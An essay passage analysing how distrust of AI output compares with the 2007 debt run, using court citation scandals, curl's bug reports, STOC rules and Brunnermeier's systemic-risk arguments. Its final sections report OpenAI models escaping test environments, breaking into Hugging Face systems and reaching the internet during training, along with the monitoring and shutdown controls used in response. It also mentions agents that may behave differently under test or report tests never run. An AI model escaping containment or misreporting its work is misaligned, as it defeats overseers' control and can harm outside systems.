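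A few judges have gone further and forbidden AI. Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, barred lawyers from using it to prepare filings, with an exception for search engines. That exception has become harder to apply now that search engines write answers themselves, because a lawyer could break the ban without deciding to use AI. In England, a senior prosecutor recently cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to an excerpt quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

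Other bans cover particular uses. A police officer in England asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement that way. Some American law schools, including Berkeley, bar AI from most coursework.

A ban on AI resembles a run more closely than a certificate requirement does, because it stops lawyers from using the tool however accurate its output is. Courts seem to demand checking more often than they ban AI, and even the Fifth Circuit, which refused to require certificates, left lawyers free to use AI as long as they got their citations right.

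### Did lawyers use AI less?

Lawyers' use of AI has grown. In the American Bar Association's technology surveys, the share using it rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a 2026 industry report in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools at work. In another survey, 96 percent of summer associates, the law students who work at firms during the summer, said they used AI on the job, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

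These surveys covered different groups, and AI use might have grown even faster without the scandals. But a general drop in use would have shown up in at least one of the surveys.

### Did they check more?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly, and the number of cases is a poor substitute. It depends on four things:

N = F × h × (1 − v) × r

F is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, h is the chance that the AI puts an invented citation in one, v is the share of those filings that the filer catches in time, and r is the chance that a court notices and writes about one the filer missed. We can observe N, but not these four quantities.

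The number of cases involving American lawyers rose nearly fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. If 30 percent of lawyers used AI in 2024, the number of users could not have grown much more than threefold, so something else must have changed too. Charlotin's searches probably don't explain the rise, because the database began in 2025 and has had plenty of time to pick up older cases, yet it lists only 14 for 2024. But judges and opponents may have become more suspicious, which would raise r.

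The AI systems may also have invented more citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The earliest invented or mismatched about 25 percent of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in a brief with ten citations rose from about 12 percent to 49 percent. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

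So the surge in 2025 makes it unlikely that lawyers were checking much more than before, even though they could all have learned from the *Mata* scandal two years earlier. It doesn't prove that they checked less. The programmer Simon Willison had expected the publicity around *Mata* to keep lawyers from repeating the mistake, and later called that expectation naive (Willison 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

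The apparent decline in 2026 is harder to interpret. Charlotin attributes it mostly to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues' results don't show steady improvement, but the newest model they cover is now a year old. Lawyers can also connect an AI assistant to a database of real cases, so it looks up citations instead of guessing. This moves part of the checking into the tool, so the number of cases would fall even if lawyers were no more careful.

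### Why skip such a cheap check?

Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and looking up a citation takes one minute. Checking a brief with ten citations then costs $50. If half of such briefs contain a fake citation and getting caught costs $3,000, checking is worth it when the chance of a fake being caught is above about 3 percent. Any damage to the lawyer's reputation lowers that threshold.

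Some lawyers who skip the check may be as sure of the tool as Schwartz was. Others blame a lack of time, as Liu and colleagues found in court records, and some may expect nobody to look. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) describes research in which service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. An opponent in court usually pays attention, but not always. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had been using AI to argue it.

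People who represent themselves often don't know that AI can invent cases, and they can't afford the commercial databases. Free lookup tools exist, but filers need to know there is a reason to use them. When filers don't check their citations, their opponents, judges and judges' clerks have to.

Lawyers who get caught don't always fix the problem either. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who had to correct a brief that cited fake cases. Their corrected brief contained more of them.

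### Blaming the lawyer

Perhaps these scandals did little damage to trust in AI because people blamed the lawyers. Judges encourage that view. Castel faulted the lawyers for failing to check, and in December 2026 Nebraska's Supreme Court repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. The cases also rarely harm a particular product's reputation. Only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers identify the tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold specifically to lawyers.

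This probably helped AI use to keep growing, but it doesn't explain why so many lawyers still didn't check, since we would expect someone who blames the scandals on carelessness to be more careful. Use may also have risen even though trust fell. A lawyer who believes a tool invents one citation in 15 can still save hours by letting it write a draft and then looking up every case.

Blaming the lawyer depends on citations being easy to check. Schwartz had no good excuse because he had already searched a free website and not found *Varghese*. If checking had taken as long as writing the brief, his colleagues might have concluded that the tool was useless for legal research, and that conclusion would make many users abandon it at once. Money market funds in August 2007 had no similarly quick way to check the mortgages behind the commercial paper they held.

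Legal work may be losing some of this protection. Hicks notes that even the strongest models sometimes drop good arguments, concede points unnecessarily, or rely on decisions that other courts have set aside. Every case cited in such a brief can be real, and finding the fault takes a lawyer who knows the dispute. Automated checkers have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It reliably spotted cases that didn't exist but missed nearly half of the wrong page numbers. An opponent is also less likely to expose a weak argument than a fake case, because the weak argument helps the opponent.

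## AI-written code and research papers

Courts can fine a lawyer who files invented citations. Software projects and academic conferences have much less power over the strangers who send them work, and they usually have to check it themselves. As AI made code, bug reports and papers easier to produce, some projects and conferences changed their rules for accepting submissions.

### More use and less trust

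Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year, and more than 49,000 took part in 2025. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

| Share of developers who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
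| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |
| View AI tools favourably | Over 70% | 60% |

Use and trust moved in opposite directions. Of those asked, 84 percent used AI or planned to, and 46 percent distrusted its output. These shares add up to 130 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 30 percent of them were in both groups.

The importer with the easy check would also have kept using a system she doubted, while checking its work. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, describes developers who use AI widely for drafts but do the verification and debugging themselves, especially on complex tasks. Running code is often a quick way to test it, but a quick test can miss the mistake in code that is "almost right, but not quite", as The Decoder describes much AI-written code. Most developers in the survey spent more time fixing AI-generated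 code than they had expected.

Trust could have fallen without any bad news, since people who start using a tool see its mistakes for themselves. The survey's respondents are also volunteers, mostly recruited through Stack Overflow's own channels. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that in 2025 the question about use changed from yes or no to how often people used AI, which may account for part of the rise in reported use. The results came out in July 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so developers may trust them more now.

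### curl stops paying for bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data, with many billions of installations. Its maintainers, led by Daniel Stenberg, used to pay people who found security flaws in it and reported them through a site called HackerOne. Such a scheme is known as a bug bounty.

Generative AI made it easy to write a vulnerability report that looked professional but was completely false. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one in which the supposedly faulty function didn't exist, the debugging session was made up, and the crash didn't happen.

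curl first tried banning people who sent such reports, according to Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop*. The reports kept coming, and at the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for them and left HackerOne.

Bad reports can ruin a bounty. Suppose a report of a real flaw is worth 20 hours of a maintainer's time, and assessing any report takes three hours. Reading reports is then worthwhile only if more than 15 percent of them are real. But if the reward is $500, someone who thinks a report has a 2 percent chance of being right can expect to make $10 by sending it, which is good pay for five minutes with a chatbot. The bounty therefore encouraged people to send reports that curl's maintainers would rather not have received.

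Ending the payments removed that reward, but honest researchers also lost income, including those who didn't use AI. According to a news article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. curl still welcomed valid reports but no longer paid anyone for them.

### Too many good reports

Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the false reports had been practically gone since spring, and that reports were now typically accurate, though much too long. The end of the bounty may have helped, but AI models were also improving, and it's hard to separate their effects.

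People kept sending reports after the payments stopped. Better AI had solved the problem of false reports but increased the workload. In the few months before October 2026, curl received hundreds of reports, all involving AI to some extent. Stenberg noted in a weekly update of October 24, 2026, that about ten arrived each day during one stretch that month. At three hours each, those would take 30 hours of work a day, or about four full-time jobs, even if every report were true.

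So curl tightened its terms again, although it had more reason to trust what people sent. Since October 26, it has told people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, where outsiders can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explained the change as a way to cope with an avalanche of reports. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Reports of serious flaws stay private on HackerOne, which curl is using again. Stenberg accepts that publicity gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

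curl also cut the number of proposed code changes that one contributor may have open at a time to two, whether or not the contributor uses AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their AI agents produced.

Some people have urged curl's maintainers to ignore all AI reports. Stenberg replies that this would leave users exposed to real flaws, and that some maintainers have customers who pay for secure releases. The maintainers have no substitute for learning that their code is unsafe, whereas a money market fund that stopped buying asset-backed commercial paper in August 2007 could earn almost the same interest elsewhere.

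The curl project has even asked for more AI reports. It signed up for a scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5, all but one rated low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The project also uses AI tools to review its own code.

Newsroom America reports that Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because AI lets readers produce them faster than he can check them. This shuts out correct reports along with wrong ones, but it probably does less harm than it would at curl, since an error in a textbook rarely puts anyone in immediate danger.

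### Twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The STOC committee's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it significantly easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and perhaps many more if it did nothing.

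The committee therefore limited each author to five submissions. It also posts every paper publicly under its authors' names, although STOC had hidden names from reviewers since 2023. For each paper, an author has to record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. The committee calls these rules experiments.

STOC's public list nevertheless reached 1,665 papers, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. If three members read every paper, each would read about 50, though outside reviewers share the load. The number still under review may be lower, because a paper without a video by November 16 counted as withdrawn. Nobody knows how many papers would have come in without the rules, but a limit of five can't do much when many people each submit one or two.

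The video is the closest thing here to a haircut. A repo borrower has to put some of its own money into the bonds, and a STOC author has to put time into understanding the paper. Someone who generated five papers with a few prompts would have to learn enough to explain all five. The video may also make checking cheaper, since a reviewer can hear whether the author understands the main idea instead of trying to guess from the text. (The limit of five is more like a smaller credit line, which European repo lenders also seem to have used.)

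Some good papers will suffer under STOC's new rules. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, without considering its technical merits. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow worries that judging videos will hurt non-native English speakers. The limit of five may also hurt students whose advisors write many papers, because every joint paper counts towards the advisor's limit.

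The conference still allows both authors and reviewers to use AI. The previous year, it offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini, as STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* describes.

### Papers as evidence about people

University departments count papers when they hire. That worked, to some extent, because it was hard to write a good paper without being a good researcher. AI has weakened this link, and in *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (November 2026) quotes a hiring proposal from a group of theory faculty. Departments would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, which the candidate would choose. They would also test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands those works, perhaps in a blackboard talk.

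A department that counts papers without reading them is much like an investor who relies on a credit rating. Under the proposal, the department would start examining the papers, and a limit on how many can be listed would give it time to do so. Papers from before July 2026 are exempt, presumably because their authors are more likely to have done the work themselves. But the limit also applies to new papers written without AI.

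Departments have few easy ways to tell these apart. Fortnow expects authors to word their AI disclosures carefully, or even misleadingly, once departments use them to judge people. Recommendation letters are also losing value because many now seem to come from AI. But Fortnow points out that rewarding quantity was a problem long before AI, and wonders why it took AI to make people put quality first.

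The computer vision conference CVPR sorts people by their record instead. Under its 2027 rules, authors may submit only one paper if neither they nor their co-authors have had a paper accepted at any of a list of venues. CVPR calls this a reciprocal-reviewer quota, which suggests that the aim is partly to find enough reviewers, but it still turns away a newcomer's second paper unread. Investors in commercial paper similarly used simple labels to sort programs in late 2007.

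Reviewers may be cutting back on checking too. ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier. Jessica, who had submitted papers there, reports in the blog post *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* that about half of the reviews she received scored above 50 percent on Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. This is one person's experience, and detectors make mistakes. But if many reviewers pass on an AI's opinion without testing it, the reviews protect the conference much less than their number suggests.

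### Haircuts or runs?

The table sorts these responses by whether the receiver asked for more or refused work.

| Who and when | Change | Type | Good work affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl, before 2026 | Bans people who send false AI reports | Refusal of particular senders | Anything useful they might have sent later |
| curl, end of January 2026 | Stops paying for reports | Withdrawal of payment from everyone | Honest researchers lose their reward |
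| curl, October 2026 | Makes minor reports public and limits open code changes | Higher requirement | Some good changes have to wait |
| STOC, for 2027 | Requires names and videos, with at most five papers per author | Higher requirement | Extra papers and badly presented ones |
| CVPR, for 2027 | Limits teams without a record to one paper | Requirement based on reputation | Newcomers' other papers |
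| Theory faculty, proposed in 2026 | Count three recent works and test understanding | Higher requirement | Any further recent papers |
| Knuth, 2026 | Pauses error reports | Refusal of everyone | All correct reports |

curl began by banning only the people who had sent false reports, and later raised its requirements. Commercial paper investors followed roughly the same order when they fled in August 2007 and became choosier afterwards, but they began by avoiding almost everything. STOC raised its requirements without first refusing submissions.

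The actions resemble those of 2007 more than the motives do. Repo lenders raised haircuts because the value of the bonds had become more doubtful. At curl, only the bans and the end of the bounty were responses to false work. Its October rules came after the reports had become accurate and were a response to volume, as was Knuth's pause. STOC was worried about volume, mediocre papers, and authors who couldn't explain their results. A tighter rule is therefore a poor measure of how much people distrust AI, because sometimes it means only that AI now produces work faster than people can read it.

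### A proof checked within a day

Computers can check some mathematical proofs, so checking them hardly depends on how many people are available to read them. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The day after the models found the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. The company published the result on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

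In an ordinary math paper, the author skips steps that an expert can fill in, but a Lean proof has to include every step. It starts with exact definitions and a statement of the theorem. A small program then checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. Translating a long proof into this form used to take people a lot of work. AI can now do much of it, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes this ability as changing mathematics.

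Checking a proof with Lean takes the reader almost no effort and catches essentially every logical mistake. It also makes the AI's general reputation irrelevant, since a mathematician could believe that a model gets half its proofs wrong and still accept one that Lean has approved. Investors who relied on an AAA rating were also relying on somebody else's check, but they couldn't repeat it themselves, whereas anyone can run Lean again.

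A person still has to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant. If someone defined a type of wave so badly that no such wave could exist, Lean would accept almost any claim about all waves of that type. But reading a statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading the whole proof.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems on October 6, 42 percent of them with complete Lean proofs. By October 10, three of the release's proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

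Software has a partial equivalent in the reproducer, a short program that triggers a reported bug. Reproducers used to be hard to write, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. Running one shows whether the bug is real, but not whether it could harm anyone. AI still judges that poorly, so a maintainer may have to spend hours even on an accurate report.

### Correct but not understood

Lean also can't make anyone understand a proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. His advisor, Michael Sipser, then asked him for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

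Mathematicians want that intuition partly because it helps them solve other problems and decide which ones are worth solving. A STOC paper could have a perfect Lean proof and an author who can't say why the theorem matters, so machine checking wouldn't remove the committee's reason for asking for a video.

OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Mathematicians have started revising the manuscripts. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public project, announced on Terence Tao's blog on October 24, that invites specialists to clarify proofs and add missing citations. Fortnow thinks critics of OpenAI's writing forget how unclear human proofs often are, especially in early versions.

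OpenAI's models also proved the Unique Games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof closely with several other experts, including Håstad, and then gave two whiteboard talks on it. A repeat of the talks was to take two hours, with the first hour just for background. Moshkovitz's group had help from GPT-6 Astra, and Fortnow suggests asking an AI when a step in a proof is too hard to follow. AI may therefore also make proofs easier to understand, though a person still has to do the learning.

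## Could distrust of AI spread everywhere at once?

The courts, curl and STOC changed their rules at different times and for different reasons, whereas many lenders withdrew at once in 2007. Five conditions affected how suddenly they withdrew, and each has a possible equivalent in AI use.

| Condition | Short-term debt in 2007 | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common exposure | Many lenders held paper backed by similar mortgages | Many users rely on the same few models |
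| An advantage in leaving first | Early leavers got all their money back | Early leavers avoid a loss that others suffer |
| The ability to leave | Lenders could wait a few days and buy something else | Users can switch models or do the work themselves |
| A guarantor | Some programs had a bank's full promise of cash, others didn't | Someone covers the cost of wrong output |
| Past deals | Most paper matured within weeks | Users have built on work they accepted long ago |

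### One flaw and many users

A few companies supply most of the AI that people use. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its estimate is a year old, so the percentages may have changed.

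Switching away from a flawed model doesn't help if the rival has the same flaw. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. (These were multiple-choice questions. A long task can go wrong in many more ways, so models may fail at it less alike.)

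Similar errors also weaken automated checking. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, written for the central bankers' symposium at Jackson Hole in August, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) considers having a panel of AI systems check another system's work. If the errors of any two checkers have a correlation of ρ, the average verdict of n checkers is only as reliable as that of

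n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 100 is worth about two independent checkers. With a correlation of 0.1, it is worth about nine. Brunnermeier therefore recommends building the checkers on different models and training data.

Common exposure is most dangerous when people can't tell which output a flaw affects. If a popular model misreads the dates on one country's invoices, users elsewhere have little reason to worry. But if researchers showed that it sometimes reports tests it never ran, any of its work might be wrong. All its users could read that news the same morning, and they might all sharply raise their estimates of its error rate at once.

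### Is there a prize for leaving first?

Unlike a depositor in a bank run, an AI user who quits usually takes nothing from those who stay, and may even help them. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its new model, Astra, had strained its computing capacity. Each subscriber who left at that point freed some capacity for the others. Subscribers also had a reason to stay, since they might not have been able to rejoin.

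One exception arises when replacements are scarce. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI to prepare their accounts, and only 100 accountants are free to take over. If a scandal made every firm switch back, only the first 100 to hire would get an accountant. A firm that expects this might hire one early even though it still trusts its AI, just as a depositor who expects a run might withdraw from a sound bank.

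Financial markets are another exception. Brunnermeier expects people to trade less if they can't understand why AI traders are moving prices, and some may leave for markets that exclude AI. Those who sell before the others leave will probably get a better price.

Investors in AI companies would have a similar reason to hurry. According to Brunnermeier, the software industry lost about a fifth of its market value within weeks in early 2026 because investors feared that AI agents would replace its products. Those investors were reacting to AI's success, but investors could sell shares in AI companies just as quickly. If a developer ran out of money as a result, users who still trusted its model could lose access to it.

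### Staying without trust

Users who no longer trust an AI system may still need it. Brunnermeier gives the example of satellite navigation, which has made paper maps harder to buy and people worse at finding their way without help.

There is some direct evidence that AI can erode skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before that, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so other factors, such as a heavier workload, may have contributed.

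AI can also stop people from learning a skill. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those who practised without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on an exam taken without the chatbot. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

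Neither study shows that an organization can't go back to working without AI. But even a partial loss of skill changes the importer's decision. Suppose she is out of practice, so doing a shipment by hand now costs her an extra $300. The error rate at which she would stop using AI output unchecked then rises from 15 percent to 30 percent.

Dependence can also give her more reason to check. If quitting would cost her $300 more, even the $400 check is worth using at error rates between 25 and 50 percent. But if she also now catches only 60 percent of mistakes instead of 80, the check is never worth using, and she keeps using the system unchecked until the error rate reaches 30 percent.

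A good system may make such dependence harder to notice. In Biswas's simulation, users with a good AI and hard tasks relied on themselves in only 4.5 percent of the cases where they would have done better alone, compared with 26.4 percent with a poor AI.

Someone else could still force users to leave. In August 2026 American lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Brunnermeier thinks a kill switch for AI trading would be partly an illusion. Trading programs supply most of the liquidity in some markets, so turning them off could leave hedges half-finished and nobody to trade with. He proposes keeping a separate, slower market for people, which would preserve their skills and provide a fallback but make the market less efficient in normal times.

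### Who could stand behind AI output?

Insurance could protect an AI user from losses, as banks' guarantees protected some lenders in 2007. If an insurer paid the importer $2,000 for every mistake, she would have no reason to check. At an error rate of 1 percent, the fair premium would be $20 per shipment.

Shared flaws make this hard to insure. An insurer that covers 10,000 such shipments expects to pay $200,000. If the mistakes are independent, it will almost always pay between $140,000 and $260,000. But if the risk is instead a 1 percent chance that a single flaw ruins every shipment, it will pay either nothing or $20 million. Insurers have been wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

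A government could afford a $20 million bill and much larger ones. But frightened lenders want dollars, which a central bank can create, and nobody can create correct answers in the same way. Compensation may satisfy an importer who overpaid customs duty, but it is a poor substitute for a correct medical diagnosis.

The law could also make developers pay for mistakes, but only up to what they could afford, as with Circle's promise to cover its losses. Another option is to require a person to approve important AI decisions and take responsibility for them. Brunnermeier points out that somebody who can't understand a decision will approve it blindly, so the rule would make someone accountable without giving them control over the decision.

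Certification would give users evidence instead of money. Drug regulators do this well, but Brunnermeier argues that AI agents are harder to certify than drugs. A drug stays the same after approval, while a developer can update an agent every month. An agent might also behave differently during a test, which a drug can't do, and it can act in ways nobody thought to test, while a drug has a limited range of effects.

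Brunnermeier therefore wants regulators to renew their approval with each version, and to have a more capable model than any they allow companies to release. The second would be hard to meet, since regulators would presumably have to get that model from the companies they supervise. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has also asked governments to strengthen public institutions so they can test models before release. A test result would help ordinary users most if it gave a believable upper limit on the error rate, as a bank stress test does for losses.

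### Doubt about work already accepted

A company that stops using an AI system still has the code, contracts and reports the system helped to produce, whereas a money market fund that stopped buying asset-backed commercial paper usually held none within weeks.

Suppose the company accepted 1,000 pieces of AI work a week for a year before learning that the system had a hidden fault. Reviewing all 52,000 pieces at ten minutes each would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of work for one person. Later work may also depend on earlier work. If a report relies on ten earlier results, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is nearly 10 percent.

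The review would be much shorter if the company knew which model had produced each piece. Brunnermeier discusses digital signatures that record where content came from. These signatures can't prove the content is true, and people can remove or forge them. But a reliable record would let the company recall only the affected work, as shops do with contaminated spinach.

Doubt about AI's past work doesn't necessarily reduce its current use. The developer may fix the fault in the next version, and the company may use that version to review the old output. This would be much cheaper than hiring people to review it, though the new version might miss the same errors.

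### A tipping point in trust

Brunnermeier worries more about the people and institutions that check AI than about its users. AI makes answers so easy to produce that their number grows until there aren't enough people to check them, even though checking any single answer may still be easier than finding it. He expects the volume to overwhelm rating agencies and the regulators who review new financial products, as it overwhelmed curl's maintainers.

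In his account, people can reasonably trust experts they don't understand if somebody understands each part of the subject and institutions can notice and punish poor work. AI could undermine both conditions, because it may act on patterns that no person can translate into familiar concepts. He calls the result asymmetric understanding, since AI agents could predict people's reactions much better than people could predict the agents' reactions.

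Two feedback loops could widen the gap. As people delegate more work to AI, developers learn from it and improve their models, which encourages more delegation. Markets also become harder for people to follow when many AI agents interact, which encourages delegation too. If AI advances slowly, society's understanding falls at first and then recovers as new institutions develop. If it advances too fast, understanding may fall past a tipping point, after which regulation becomes less effective and the gap keeps growing.

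Brunnermeier calls the exercise speculative and thinks AI's benefits probably outweigh its risks. He uses his curves only as illustrations, doesn't estimate where the tipping point lies, and leaves measuring the gap to future research.

Brunnermeier's tipping point would also look very different from a run. Lenders who lost trust in August 2007 took their money elsewhere. In his scenario, people lose trust in the institutions that check AI but still hand over more of their decisions to AI, so total use could keep rising.

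### A stress test for a missing model

Brunnermeier proposes a new stress test for finance. Central banks would assume that a widely used AI model fails, is compromised or suddenly disappears. They would then check whether banks could switch to a rival model, return to an older one, and keep essential services running.

The test should make all the banks switch at the same time. If the supplier with 40 percent of the market failed, the others would need about 67 percent more capacity to replace it, assuming spending is a fair guide to computing needs. A bank that tested its switch alone would not detect this shortage. An older model might also have the same fault, especially if the same company made it.

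Some services may need a fallback that uses no AI. Several central banks already keep emergency cash in case electronic payments fail. Brunnermeier cites the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, when card payments stopped working and people could pay only in cash.

### OpenAI halts its own training

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused work on its most advanced models. It had already suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways the company's tests had missed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

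OpenAI announced the first of the two larger pauses on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). During a security test, its models had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There were also early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It didn't give a start date. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

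OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored more of its training. Its monitoring system is now meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. The system relies partly on a model's written reasoning, which isn't always an accurate account of why the model acted as it did (Fortune, 2026).

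On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level of hacking ability, and it prepared to release the model with stronger safeguards.

Monitoring and isolation failed to prevent another incident on September 20, when an agent in training got onto the public internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company had assumed the model couldn't reach the internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Other training runs depended on the same network restrictions, so it made sense to stop them too, even though they had shown no visible problems.

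Training resumed on October 1. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the pause at 11 days, counting from the incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) suggests that OpenAI decided on the wider pause only around September 25, so most of the work may have stopped for less than a week.

OpenAI has since cut off internet access for frontier models during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. Research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argued that developers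 should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

These pauses were more like BNP Paribas freezing its funds than like a run. OpenAI knew at least one thing that had gone wrong, could test the fix, and had no customers waiting for the unfinished models.

### Did customers leave?

ChatGPT seems to have stayed available during both pauses, so customers could decide whether to keep using it. Its weekly users grew by 200 million in the two months to early November (IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter, which included the Hugging Face incident and the start of the September pause (The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*).

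Revenue then stopped growing. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Some customers may have lost trust, but competition and limited computing capacity could also explain the lack of growth. Flat revenue is still nothing like the collapse of funding for structured investment vehicles in 2007.

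These incidents are a weak test of what would happen if people stopped believing ChatGPT's answers, because they involved agents in research environments and few customers had suffered any harm. A person who uses ChatGPT to draft letters could read about all of them and still reasonably expect a good letter.

### Stopping too suddenly or not stopping

If people discover that a widely used AI system has been misbehaving, they might stop using it abruptly. That would be dangerous if hospitals or banks had no fallback. Developers who fear such a reaction might also hide incidents, which would deprive others of a warning. OpenAI disclosed its incidents and kept its customers, so other developers may now be less afraid to disclose theirs.

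The opposite danger is that people find a system too useful to give up. The importer, for instance, may ignore harm to others. Suppose each mistake costs her $2,000 and other people $8,000. She should give up unchecked use at an error rate of 3 percent if she counts everyone's losses, but if she counts only her own, she carries on until 15 percent, or 30 percent if she is out of practice.

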